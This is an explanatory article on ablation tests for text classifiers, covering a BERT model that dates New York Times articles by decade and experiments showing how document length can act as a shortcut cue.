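# Checking whether a text classifier uses content: ablation tests for document length and explicit dates

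## Shortcuts, content and ablation tests

A text classifier is a program that gives each document one label from a fixed list. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and archivists can use them to estimate the age of undated pages. Developers usually judge a classifier by the share of unseen documents that it labels correctly, but that share can be high even if the classifier ignores content. For example, if most of the spam in a collection is short and most of the ordinary mail is long, a program that measures only length will do well on that collection. Researchers who suspect that a classifier relies on such a cue remove the cue and measure the share again, which they call an ablation test.

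### From language model to classifier

Many text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained on a large body of text. The usual textbook example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced. It is old and small by today's standards, but researchers still use it to study how classifiers go wrong.

BERT's tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. BERT takes at most 512 tokens at once, so it misses the end of a long article unless the developer splits the article. The encoder, a stack of twelve layers in the smaller version, then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Every layer recomputes each vector using the tokens on both sides, so "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "loan". For pretraining, which requires no human labelling, the developers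 picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the network's parameters (about 110 million internal numbers) until it predicted the originals well from the surrounding text.

To get a classifier out of the encoder, a developer adds an output layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the arithmetic. BERT puts a special token in front of every text, and the encoder's final vector for that token, *h*, stands for the text as a whole. The output layer multiplies *h* by a table of weights *W* with one column per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one:

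*y* = softmax(*hW*)

With six classes, *W* holds 768 × 6 = 4,608 weights, far fewer than the encoder has. Training requires texts with known labels. For each text, the program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Because the loss doesn't depend on the reason for a prediction, any pattern in the tokens that raises the probability of the correct label will lower it, whether that pattern is a stray phrase or an argument.

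The same loss can also update the encoder. Devlin and colleagues adjusted every parameter, but other developers freeze the encoder, keeping its pretrained parameters unchanged, and train only the layers on top. Jurafsky and Martin, among others, use "fine-tuning" for both methods, so the term alone doesn't show which one was used. For example, *Text2Time* (Gunasekaran, Babrich and colleagues, 2023), a study that sorts New York Times articles by decade, describes its BERT model as fine-tuned although the model's parameters stayed frozen.

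Some researchers run both versions. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), a study of a French encoder, trains the whole network to measure its best performance, then trains only the output layers to judge the encoder by itself. The difference can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), Uddin, Farazi and colleagues compared the two on RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, averaging results over 11 datasets. With 512 labelled texts, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder's last layer got 87.2% right, compared with 93.2% for full training. With 8,192 texts, the figures were 91.3% and 94.7%.

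Part of that gap comes from how one extracts vectors from the frozen encoder. Uddin and colleagues wrapped each text in 16 different fill-in-the-blank sentences and gave the vectors from twelve layers to the linear classifier, which then reached 92.5% and 94.1%. On six further datasets, the same method scored two to three points below full training. The special token's vector is especially weak. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that it does not represent a sentence meaningfully before fine-tuning.

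A frozen encoder limits which unwanted cues the layers on top can pick up. A cue that is barely detectable in the frozen vectors may become easy to use once training can change them, so a test that finds no reliance on a cue in a frozen model does not rule it out in a fully trained one. In *Natural Language Processing*, a practical course for students, Arabov (2026) allows fixed embeddings (frozen vectors) when computing power is limited, but tells students to document how this choice affects the scope of their conclusions.

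### Why a random split hides a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but that the developers did not mean the classifier to use. Content is the part of the text that they did mean it to use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They call the cue a shortcut feature and use "shortcut" for the whole decision rule, which works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. They also concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". What counts as content therefore depends on the classifier's purpose, which somebody has to state before a test result can mean much.

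The cues can be subtler than a word count. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven types of cue in reviews and other short texts. The benchmark is history by now, since it tested BERT and Llama models that newer systems have long overtaken, but it still gives a fair idea of the range:

- **Occurrence:** a particular word, any of its synonyms, or any member of a category goes with the label. In one version the word "honestly" appeared in every five-star review, half of the three-star reviews and no one-star review.
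- **Style:** formal wording goes with one label and casual wording with another, or imitation Shakespeare with one and imitation Hemingway with another.
- **Concept:** in beer reviews where the label concerns only how the beer feels in the mouth, a passage about its smell goes with high ratings.

A written year would fit under occurrence, as a member of a category. Document length fits none of the seven types.

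Ordinary testing misses such cues because the test documents contain them too. Suppose a housing office wants to sort letters into complaints and enquiries, and has 1,000 old letters, 500 of each. Complaints used to arrive through a web form that printed "Form 7" at the top, while enquiries came by post. A developer shuffles the letters, trains a classifier on 800 and tests it on the other 200. Every complaint in the test set has "Form 7" at the top, so a rule that looks only for those two words scores 100%. A rule that depends on what the writers want might score 95%, because some letters are ambiguous. If the office then moves all its post to the web form, the "Form 7" rule will mark every letter as a complaint.

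Shuffling causes the problem because it makes the training half and the test half alike, apart from chance differences, so any link between cue and label appears in both. A larger test set drawn the same way only measures the same mistake more precisely. Geirhos and colleagues show this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons were in the other two. A small network classified new pictures of that kind easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures of the original kind could not show which of the three rules (shape, position or pixel count) the network was using. Haroon (2026) makes the same complaint in *When Benchmarks Mislead*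 about fake-news detection, where researchers commonly train on 80% of one dataset and test on the remaining 20%.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a cue because the cue predicts the label in a dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the example of the word "never" in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which one label marks a contradiction. The odds of that label are nearly three times as high when "never" is present as when it is absent. As they point out, this alone does not show that a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on the word. Statistics on the data can only identify cues that a model might use, and finding out whether it does use them requires testing the model.

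### Dating documents, where a year can be a clue or a giveaway

Document dating means predicting when a text was written or published. Researchers mostly treat it as classification, with spans of time as the classes. *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Raihan and Zampieri, 2026) uses a Portuguese collection with one class per century from the sixteenth to the twentieth, and a British one that divides 1710 to 1920 into three seventy-year periods. Other researchers use decades.

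Document length is a likely shortcut in this task. Newspapers print longer articles in some periods than in others, and a digital archive may hold full texts for recent years but only the opening lines of older articles. Length then correlates with date for reasons that have little to do with language or events. Few, if any, uses call for a classifier that depends on how much of an article was scanned.

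Years in the text are harder to classify as a shortcut or as content. Suppose an archivist has a box of undated clippings. If a clipping mentions the election of 1988, that is legitimate evidence of its date, and a human expert would use it first. Unless it is a forecast, the clipping is almost certainly no older than 1988, but it may be much newer. For this archivist, a year inside the article counts as content. A publication date printed above the article does not, because the clippings in the box have lost theirs, and a classifier that depends on it will fail on the documents that need dating.

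A linguist might instead want to know whether newspaper prose changed enough between 1960 and 2010 to reveal an article's decade by style alone. For the linguist, any year in the text is a shortcut, and presidents' names may be too. The same classifier would therefore mislead the linguist even though it is sound for the other person. Gunasekaran and colleagues come close to holding both views. They remove publication dates because a classifier could use them to "cheat", but later describe years and dates as natural features of the articles.

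### Ablation in two forms

Ablation means removing or neutralising one part of the input to see how performance changes. In a retraining ablation, the researcher removes the cue from both the training and the test texts and trains a new model. Haroon did this by cutting every article in a collection to at most 50 words before both training and testing. In a test-time ablation, the researcher removes the cue only from the test texts and runs the original model on them. A retraining ablation gives evidence about whether a model can perform the task without the cue, and a test-time ablation about whether an existing model relies on it, so a study needs to state which one it ran.

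### Counting the errors

To see whether performance changed, one needs a measure of it. Suppose a classifier dates 200 articles from three decades, with these results:

| True decade | Labelled 1970s | Labelled 1980s | Labelled 1990s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 1980s | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| 1990s | 0 | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 110 | 200 |

This is a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones. The diagonal cells count correct answers, and every other cell counts one kind of error. Here, 20 articles from the 1980s were misclassified as being from the 1990s. Some authors swap the rows and columns. *Logistic Regression*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, puts the system's output in the rows, so it helps to check the layout before interpreting a matrix.

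Accuracy is the share of all documents that the classifier labels correctly, here (30 + 30 + 88) / 200, or 74%. Recall is the share of one class's documents that it labels correctly. Recall is 30 out of 60, or 50%, for the 1980s and 88% for the 1990s. Precision is the share of the documents assigned to a class that belong to it. The classifier put 50 articles in the 1980s and 30 of them belonged there, so its precision for that class is 60%.

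F1 combines precision and recall for one class through their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the 1980s, that gives 0.55. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes an equivalent formula that is quicker to calculate by hand: twice the number of correct answers, divided by the sum of the number of documents in the class and the number of times the classifier chose it. Here, that is 60 / (60 + 50). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes. With 0.75 for the 1970s and 0.84 for the 1990s, it is 0.71.

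Macro-F1 is useful when classes differ in size. A program that labelled all 200 articles "1990s" would have an accuracy of 50%, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.22 because it would identify no articles from the other two decades. Raihan and Zampieri report macro-F1 because their periods contain uneven numbers of texts.

Two formulas are called macro F1. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers average the F1 scores, as above, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the table above, the results hardly differ (0.711 against 0.713), but in extreme cases the gap can reach 0.5. Ablation tests often depend on differences of a few points, so the scores before and after ablation have to come from the same formula.

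## A worked case: dating New York Times articles by decade

In 2023, Gunasekaran and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to identify the decade a New York Times article came from, and it was right for 82% of test articles. The result surprised them, so they suspected the classifier was using a shortcut. They ran one ablation for years written in the text and another for article length, and published the figures for every decade. Other researchers had by then worked on document dating for almost twenty years without agreeing on whether a written year was fair evidence.

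### Dating before 2023

Chambers (2012), in *Labeling Documents with Timestamps*, counts de Jong, Rode and Hiemstra among the first to date documents automatically, in 2005. Their program compares word frequencies. It gives each year *Y* a score for a document *D*:

score(*Y*) = Σ P(*w* | *D*) × log( P(*w* | *Y*) / P(*w* | *C*) )

The sum runs over the words *w* in the document. P(*w* | *D*) is the word's share of the document, P(*w* | *Y*) is its share of all text from year *Y*, and P(*w* | *C*) is its share of the whole collection. A word raises the score for 1998 if it was more common that year than in the whole collection, and lowers it if it was rarer. The program picks the year with the highest score.

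Chambers reran this method on New York Times articles from ten years between 1995 and 2006. It named the right year for 24.1% of them, where guessing would get 10%. A classifier trained on the same words to tell the years apart directly got 45.1%. Chambers treated written years as content, and adding the grammar around each one ("since 1997", for instance) and the names of people and places brought accuracy to 51.4%. A second classifier judged whether each written year fell before, during or after the year of publication. An article about a planetarium that won't open "until February 2000", for example, was probably not written after 2000. Combining the two classifiers raised accuracy to 53.4%.

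In the same year, Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012), in *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, instead deleted every date that a tagging program could find, and all other numbers, from both the training and the test texts. They did this partly because the tagger covered only three languages and they wanted a method that could work without a tagger. After training on Wikipedia biographies, their program dated short stories published between 1798 and 2008 with a median error of 19 years.

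Later methods used neural networks. Vashishth, Dasgupta and colleagues describe the one in *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (2019) as the first for dating documents. It chose the right year for 58.9% of New York Times articles from 1987 to 1996. Among Associated Press articles, they found it less accurate on those that mentioned no year. In *BiTimeBERT* (2022), a version of BERT pretrained with date information reached 51.5% accuracy on another set of New York Times articles, compared with 37.0% for a version without it.

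These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the years, test articles and splits differ. Chambers found that more than 10% of the New York Times articles in the collection were exact or near copies of others, and therefore trained and tested on different months. Vashishth and colleagues split their articles at random.

Gunasekaran and colleagues cite little of this work. They mention de Jong's method but write that they found only one earlier paper, from 2017, on exactly their problem.

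### Collecting and cleaning the articles

The team took article addresses from the newspaper's archive service and downloaded the texts one at a time with a scraping program. They had hoped to cover a hundred years but stopped at 1960 because downloading was slow and older digitised articles are scarcer. They collected 367,809 articles from the 1960s to the 2010s, an average of about 61,300 per decade, but don't give the number for each decade.

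Some of the downloaded texts included a notice that the full text of a digitised archive article was unavailable, and others included a warning about old web browsers. The archive notice presumably appears only on older articles, so a classifier could have used it to predict the decade. Some texts also included the publication date as a month, day and year. Before any experiment, the team deleted the site's standard phrases and wrote a search pattern to remove the dates. Even the 82% therefore comes from texts without those phrases and, as far as the pattern worked, without the printed date.

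Cleaning left dates inside the sentences. The paper's example is a December 1997 correction to an obituary of Grayson Kirk, a former president of Columbia University. Cleaning removes the date at the top but leaves "Nov. 22" in the first sentence. The example is missing the year of the Columbia student protests both before and after cleaning, so it may come from the paper's later copy of the collection, which has the years removed.

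### The baseline and the BERT classifier

For comparison, the team first trained Naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier that doesn't use word order. It counts how often each word occurs in the training articles from each decade. To date a new article, it multiplies each decade's share of the training articles by the probabilities of all the article's words in that decade, then picks the decade with the largest product.

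Naive Bayes assigned 63% of articles to the correct decade, while guessing among six equally common decades would get about 17% right. The paper reports using the full dataset, but its 74,093 training articles and 29,317 test articles are only 28% of it. The paper reports no train-test split for the BERT classifier.

The team used the smaller version of BERT, in the variant that distinguishes capitals from lower-case letters, because they thought capitals might carry information, especially as many articles from around the 1960s lacked proper full stops. They call the model fine-tuned, but they froze BERT's own parameters and trained only five added layers, which end in a softmax over the six decades. Training went through the articles twice and took about ten and a half hours on Google Colab, a computing service that limited the team to twelve hours of continuous use.

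The BERT classifier scored 82%, 19 points above the baseline. It labelled over 93% of articles from the 1960s and 1970s correctly, but only 59.85% of those from the 2000s, and it assigned most of the rest to the 1990s or 2010s. The authors suggest that the same nouns stayed popular across these decades. Naive Bayes did better than BERT only on the 2000s, where it labelled 72.88% correctly. It may have done so by assigning the 2000s label too readily, which raises recall for that decade even if the classifier is not good at recognising it.

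The team also sorted about 250 newspaper categories by hand into eleven subject groups and trained separate models on each group. BERT beat Naive Bayes in every group. Its accuracy ranged from 63.70% for science and technology to 80.46% for international news, all below the 82% for the whole collection. This may be partly because each model had fewer articles to learn from.

### Two suspicions, two ablations

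The researchers were concerned that the classifier might have reached 82% by relying on explicit years or article length. Many articles mention years, and the average article grew from 52 words in the 1960s to 317 in the 2010s. To test each possibility, they changed the whole collection and trained a new model on the result, so both tests are retraining ablations.

In the first test, they deleted all years from the 1800s onwards. This included years outside the six decades in the collection because articles from one decade might often refer to a particular earlier period, so even a nineteenth-century year could be a clue. The new model got about 79% right. Naive Bayes fell from 63% to 61% when they removed the years from its articles.

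In the second, they truncated articles to roughly the average length in the training data, which left shorter articles unchanged. The new model got 80% right.

The figures for single decades are recalls, in percent:

| Decade | Naive Bayes | BERT, original | BERT, years removed | BERT, uniform length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 66.63 | 93.67 | 93.07 | 91.86 |
| 1970s | 93.63 | 94.81 | 94.20 | 93.77 |
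| 1980s | 51.00 | 85.16 | 83.15 | 82.23 |
| 1990s | 51.03 | 71.58 | 68.57 | 65.48 |
| 2000s | 72.88 | 59.85 | 58.29 | 58.28 |
| 2010s | 40.26 | 89.26 | 85.13 | 89.39 |
| Unweighted mean | 62.6 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Overall accuracy, as reported | 63 | 82 | about 79 | 80 |

The paper does not report the unweighted means, which give equal weight to every decade. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to every article, so the two can differ if some decades have more test articles than others. That may be why the model without years has a mean of 80.4% but a reported accuracy of about 79%.

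Removing years lowered unweighted mean recall by 2.0 points, and making lengths uniform lowered it by 2.2. The effects varied by decade. Without years, recall fell by 4.1 points for the 2010s and 3.0 for the 1990s, but by only 0.6 for the 1960s and 1970s. With uniform lengths, recall fell by 6.1 points for the 1990s and rose by 0.1 for the 2010s. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

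### What the authors concluded

Gunasekaran and colleagues take both results as evidence against a shortcut. They describe the accuracy as almost the same without years, and conclude that there is "not too much relevance on the dates in the dataset". They are firmer about length, writing that the truncation test allowed them to "prove" that article length "did not have an effect on the prediction result". But in the closing section, they list the growing length of articles among the trends that BERT "might have picked up" to reach such high accuracy.

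They also inferred that articles from different decades have distinct nouns, writing styles and content, because most of the classifier's wrong answers fell in nearby decades. Individual errors made them more doubtful about style. The classifier put one article from the 1990s in the 1980s, they think because it repeatedly mentions Moscow and the Soviets. It also put a recent piece of baseball reminiscence in the 1980s. They attribute this error to the name of Tony La Russa, a team manager in that decade, though the passage also contains the year 1988. From the second error they concluded that either their model and data were too small for style alone to reveal a decade, or American English changes too slowly for anyone to date an article without keywords.

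### Document dating with large language models

Since then, researchers have tried large language models that can date a text from a written instruction, with no training for the task. In their March 2026 evaluation, Raihan and Zampieri gave three commercial models the first 10, 50 or 100 tokens of a text and a list of periods, either alone or with five dated examples. Their baseline was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which they trained on word frequencies. With 100 tokens and five examples, the macro-F1 scores were:

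| Collection | Support vector machine | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese texts, 16th to 20th century | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| British texts, 1710–1920 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| English news snippets, 1700–2010 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

With only ten tokens, the support vector machine beat all three models on both English collections. Open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters never scored above 0.53 with five examples, but fine-tuning on 100-token texts raised their scores to between 0.61 and 0.78.

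Two papers from 2025 had already tested this use of large language models, although Raihan and Zampieri write that nobody had explored it. Both reported much worse results than theirs. Ren and Peng (2025), in *TicTac*, asked GPT-4o-mini to sort Royal Society papers from 1660 to 1880 into eleven twenty-year periods. Its F1 was 0.16, compared with 0.58 for a BERT classifier. Wang, Liang and Ren (2025), in *Temporal-Aware Soft Prompt Tuning for Automatic Text Dating*, tried three open models on the same collection, and the best also scored 0.16. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Raihan and Zampieri's, because the 2025 tests used smaller models and twenty-year periods are harder to tell apart than centuries.

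The high scores from 2026 also call for caution. Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that the models may have seen the test texts during pretraining. One of their sample prompts uses the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and a model that recognises the novel can date it without relying on its language. The difficulty of the news task is also unclear, because their overview of the collections suggests about four periods and the sample prompt lists sixteen. The makers of the commercial models have since replaced them with much stronger ones. None of the three collections resembles six decades of one newspaper, so the scores can't be compared with the 82% from 2023.

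Smaller trained models are still useful. *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well language models represent the past, uses one to estimate when a passage seems to have been written. After trying several options, the researchers chose DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and fine-tuned it to choose among 36 ten-year periods using at most 256 tokens of text. Its error on unseen texts from 1831 to 1930 was 16.7 years.

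## How length alone can give away the class

BERT's vectors hold a good deal of information about the length of a text, even though BERT has no separate input for a word count and Gunasekaran and colleagues never gave their classifier one. If the classes differ in length, a classifier can learn to use that information, sometimes to the point of ignoring the words.

### How a transformer can read length

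BERT gets most of its information about length from token positions. Before the first layer, it adds to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position, from 1 to 512. The encoder needs these position vectors to use word order, but they also reveal where a text ends. BERT puts a special marker after the last word, which might be at position 40 in a short text and 300 in a longer one. Later layers can pass that information on to the other tokens. BERT can't distinguish the lengths of texts that exceed the 512-token limit.

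Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, measured how much of this information remains at each layer of a pretrained BERT. For each layer, they averaged the token vectors of a sentence and trained a small model to estimate the number of words from the average. The rounded estimate was exactly right for 91% of sentences at the first layer and 44% at the last. In the higher layers, the estimate depended mainly on the end marker and the full stop. A classifier that only needs to tell 35-word texts from 165-word texts can use a much less precise estimate.

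Averaging the vectors, which many classifiers do, also reveals something about length. If vectors point in different directions, they partly cancel out, so their average is shorter than they are. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, give the formula for a text of *k* sentences, each with a vector of length one:

‖*μ*‖ = √(1 − *C*(*k* − 1)/*k*)

Here ‖*μ*‖ is the length of the average vector and *C* is the mean cosine distance between pairs of sentences, a measure of how much they differ in meaning. If *C* is 0.5, ‖*μ*‖ is 0.87 for two sentences, 0.74 for ten and 0.71 for a hundred. Most of the change comes in the first few sentences, and a varied short text can have a shorter average vector than a repetitive long one. Gao and colleagues argue that this variety matters more than text length itself. Still, *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary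 Prediction Tasks* (2016) reports that plain averages of word vectors, without position vectors, were enough to predict sentence length with 45% to 65% accuracy, against a baseline of 20%.

Newer models that generate text also track length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line to determine where to break it, although it receives only tokens. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports that language models store the length of a passage in the delimiter that closes it, much as BERT does in its end marker. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, found that even the shallow layers encode the length of the text so far.

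### Measuring what length is worth

Before testing a model, researchers can measure how well length predicts the label in their data. The simplest way is to compare document lengths across classes, using the median as well as the mean because a few very long documents can raise the mean a lot. In the New York Times collection, articles from the 2010s have a mean length of 317 words and a median of 214, and the longest has 17,284.

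Averages don't show how far the classes overlap. For that, one draws a curve for each class showing how common each length is, scaled so that the area under it is one. The overlap is the area that lies under both curves. It is 100% if the curves are identical and 0% if every document in one class is longer than every document in the other. For two classes of equal size, the overlap also sets a limit on what length can achieve:

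best accuracy from length alone = 1 − overlap / 2

The best rule for guessing the class from length alone picks the class whose curve is higher at the document's length. Each class makes up half of the documents, so the rule's error rate is half the overlap between the curves. Accuracy can therefore reach at most 60% when the overlap is 80%, and 75% when it is 50%.

The third measure is a length-only baseline, a classifier that receives only the word count. With two classes, a program can try every cut-off on the training texts, keep the best one and apply it to the test texts. With more classes, it needs several cut-offs or a ranking. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, labels the second sentence in each pair as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Its length baseline labels the longest second sentences as following, the medium ones as contradicting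 and the shortest as neither. This rule had a weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) of 51.02% on the raw data and 39.02% after the developers filtered it. Guessing among three equal classes would give about 33%.

A single length cut-off can miss part of the pattern. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of false statements in AI descriptions of chest X-rays, divides the answers into five groups by length. Errors occurred in 59.1% of answers in the shortest group, 34.6% in the next and 97.3% in the longest. A simple model that used only length still had an AUC of 0.843, meaning it had an 84.3% chance of scoring a random faulty answer higher than a random clean one. Adding the model's confidence and two facts about the question raised the AUC only to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated ways to detect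 false statements by language models. The score of any such detector is hard to interpret without a length baseline for comparison.

Classes often differ in length without anyone planning it. In the Urdu news corpus that Haroon used, the fake articles tend to be longer. AI-written answers tend to be longer than human ones, so *Detecting the Machine* (2026) pairs each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count. If a baseline that uses only length scores well, a classifier could succeed by using length. To test whether classifiers do this, researchers have created length differences on purpose.

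### Training sets without overlap

Baillargeon and Lamontagne (*Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, 2023) encountered the problem while trying to predict which insurance claims would become very costly. The files on those claims differed in length from the rest. In an earlier paper with Cossette, costly claims averaged 300 notes and the others 50. Public datasets rarely have such a gap, so they created the gap themselves.

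They started with Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative. The best length-only rule for these reviews had a cut-off of 92 tokens. From the training set, they deleted the negative reviews below the cut-off and the positive reviews above it. The remaining reviews were unedited and kept their labels, but length now predicted the label perfectly. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on these reviews and tested it on three sets:

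- **Matching:** test reviews filtered in the same way, so that negative ones are long and positive ones short.
- **Reversed:** the test reviews that the filter removes, so that negative ones are short and positive ones long.
- **Original:** all the test reviews.

They did the same with Yelp reviews and two collections of sentence pairs, QNLI and MNLI. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Unfiltered training, original test | Filtered training, matching test | Filtered training, reversed test | Filtered training, original test |
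|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 53.4 |
| Yelp | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| QNLI | 91.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 46.3 |
| MNLI | 82.9 | 100.0 | 13.3 | 34.1 |

The model trained on filtered reviews got 0% of the reversed Amazon reviews right, where guessing would get half. It had learned to call long reviews negative and short ones positive, regardless of content. The reversed reviews weren't unusually hard, since a model trained on unfiltered reviews got 94.1% of them right. The original set combines the matching and reversed reviews, and the filtered model got all of the matching ones and none of the reversed ones right. Its 53.4% on that set is therefore the share of reviews that fit the length rule, not evidence that it had learned a little about sentiment.

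Testing on a random split of the filtered data would have shown only the 100% score, which is higher than a model that classifies the reviews by their content can achieve.

People may write long praise differently from short praise, so the reversed reviews may differ from the training reviews in more than length. Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne had already addressed this objection for the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time, in *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature* (2022). Their LSTM, also trained on Amazon reviews with no overlap in length between the classes, got 7.0% of the reversed reviews right. They then shortened the long positive reviews and repeated the text of the short negative ones. This added no new information, but accuracy on the same reviews rose to 90.4%. The low score had therefore come from the lengths of the reversed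 reviews, not from unusual wording.

### Partial overlap

Real classes usually overlap in length. In the earlier study, the researchers also trained LSTMs on sequences of random numbers, where only length could distinguish the two classes. Accuracy was 51% at 80% overlap, barely above chance, and rose to 71% at 50% overlap, 95% at 10% and 100% with no overlap. The formula above gives limits of 60%, 75%, 95% and 100%, so at 50% overlap or less the network came within four percentage points of the highest accuracy possible from length alone.

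Random numbers give a network nothing else to learn, whereas a review has content that competes with length. Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated their RoBERTa experiment with looser cut-offs, so that the training classes overlapped by 80%, 50% or 25%. The first row for each dataset is for unfiltered training, and accuracies are again in percent:

| Training set | Overlap | Matching test | Reversed test | Original test |
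|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Amazon | 80 | 97 | 77 | 88 |
| Amazon | 50 | 98 | 38 | 70 |
| Amazon | 25 | 99 | 15 | 60 |
| Amazon | 0 | 100 | 0 | 53 |
| Yelp | 88 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Yelp | 80 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| Yelp | 50 | 99 | 43 | 75 |
| Yelp | 25 | 100 | 19 | 64 |
| Yelp | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |

As overlap fell, accuracy rose slightly on the matching reviews and dropped steeply on the reversed ones. The effect is already visible at 80% overlap, where a classifier could reach at most 60% accuracy from length alone and about 95% from content. But the overlap figure understates the strength of the length cue, because in the Amazon training set with 80% overlap, every review under 40 tokens was positive and every review over 200 was negative. Natural differences in length rarely have such sharp cutoffs, so the same overlap may do less harm in ordinary data. Each figure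 also comes from a single training run.

To find out which parts of the network learn the cue, Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained one part of RoBERTa at a time on data without length overlap:

| Part trained | Matching test | Reversed test | Original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| Encoder layers | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Classification head | 98% | 51% | 77% |

The encoder layers learned no useful cue except length. The classification head, trained on a frozen encoder, learned a mixture of length and sentiment. That version is the closest to the New York Times classifier, whose encoder was also frozen, and it suggests that freezing the encoder reduces the use of length but does not prevent it. When only the embedding layer was trained, the model was close to guessing on every set. Baillargeon and Lamontagne were surprised that this layer, which contains the position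 vectors, seemed to learn no length cue, but the model had hardly learned the task at all, so the result is weak evidence about where length information comes from.

The length cue also affected other encoders. On Yelp reviews whose classes did not overlap in length, RoBERTa-large, Electra and BigBird all scored 100% on the matching set and less than 0.03% on the reversed one.

One earlier experiment suggests that a model may not rely on length even when length predicts the label. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, trained 13 RoBERTa models on artificial sentences where two rules fitted the labels equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ended in "ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence was longer than a certain number of words. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave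 different labels. Most models used grammar rather than length, even though they strongly preferred another superficial cue, capitalisation, to grammar.

The two findings are compatible. In the artificial sentences, the grammatical rule was simple and matched every label. In the filtered reviews, length matched every label, while sentiment did not, since even a well-trained RoBERTa misjudges about 5% of Amazon reviews. Differences of a hundred tokens may also be easier to detect than differences of a few words. Whether a model that can detect length actually uses it depends largely on how well the content predicts the label.

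### Length tied to the label by sampling

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, used a weaker link between length and label. They worked with AG News, a collection of articles in four subject classes, and film descriptions labelled as thrillers or romances. They changed only which texts they sampled and did not edit the texts.

The AG News articles were divided by length into four equal groups, one for each class. From shortest to longest, the groups were assigned to world news, sports, business, and science and technology. For the film descriptions, the typical romance was long and the typical thriller short, and descriptions of medium length were dropped. In one half of the training data, 70% of the texts had the typical length for their class, and in the other half 90% did. The reversed test set contained only texts with misleading lengths,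 such as short romances and long thrillers.

The classifier averaged the token vectors from a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained a single linear layer on top. The researchers compared ordinary training, which pools the two halves of the data, with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which keeps them apart and minimises

Σ ( *R* + *λ* × (d*R*/d*w*)² )

The sum runs over the two halves, *R* is the loss on one half, and *w* is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies all the classifier's scores. The squared term is large if making the scores more or less confident would lower the loss on that half. A classifier that relies on length ought to be more confident in the half where length predicts the class correctly 90% of the time than in the half where it does so 70% of the time. No single set of scores suits both halves, so the penalty pushes training towards cues that are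 equally reliable in each, with a strength set by *λ*.

The accuracies are averages over three runs:

| Dataset | Training | Length link as in training | Length link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.756 |
| AG News | IRM | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Film genres | Ordinary | 0.794 | 0.209 |
| Film genres | IRM | 0.716 | 0.701 |

When the link between length and class was reversed, ordinary training lost 17 points on AG News and 58.5 on film genres. Length alone predicted the class correctly for 80% of texts, averaged across the two halves of the training data. The film classifier's 0.794 is about what a length-only rule would score, while the AG News classifier's 0.926 is well above that and must come partly from content. IRM lost far less under the reversal but scored lower when the link held.

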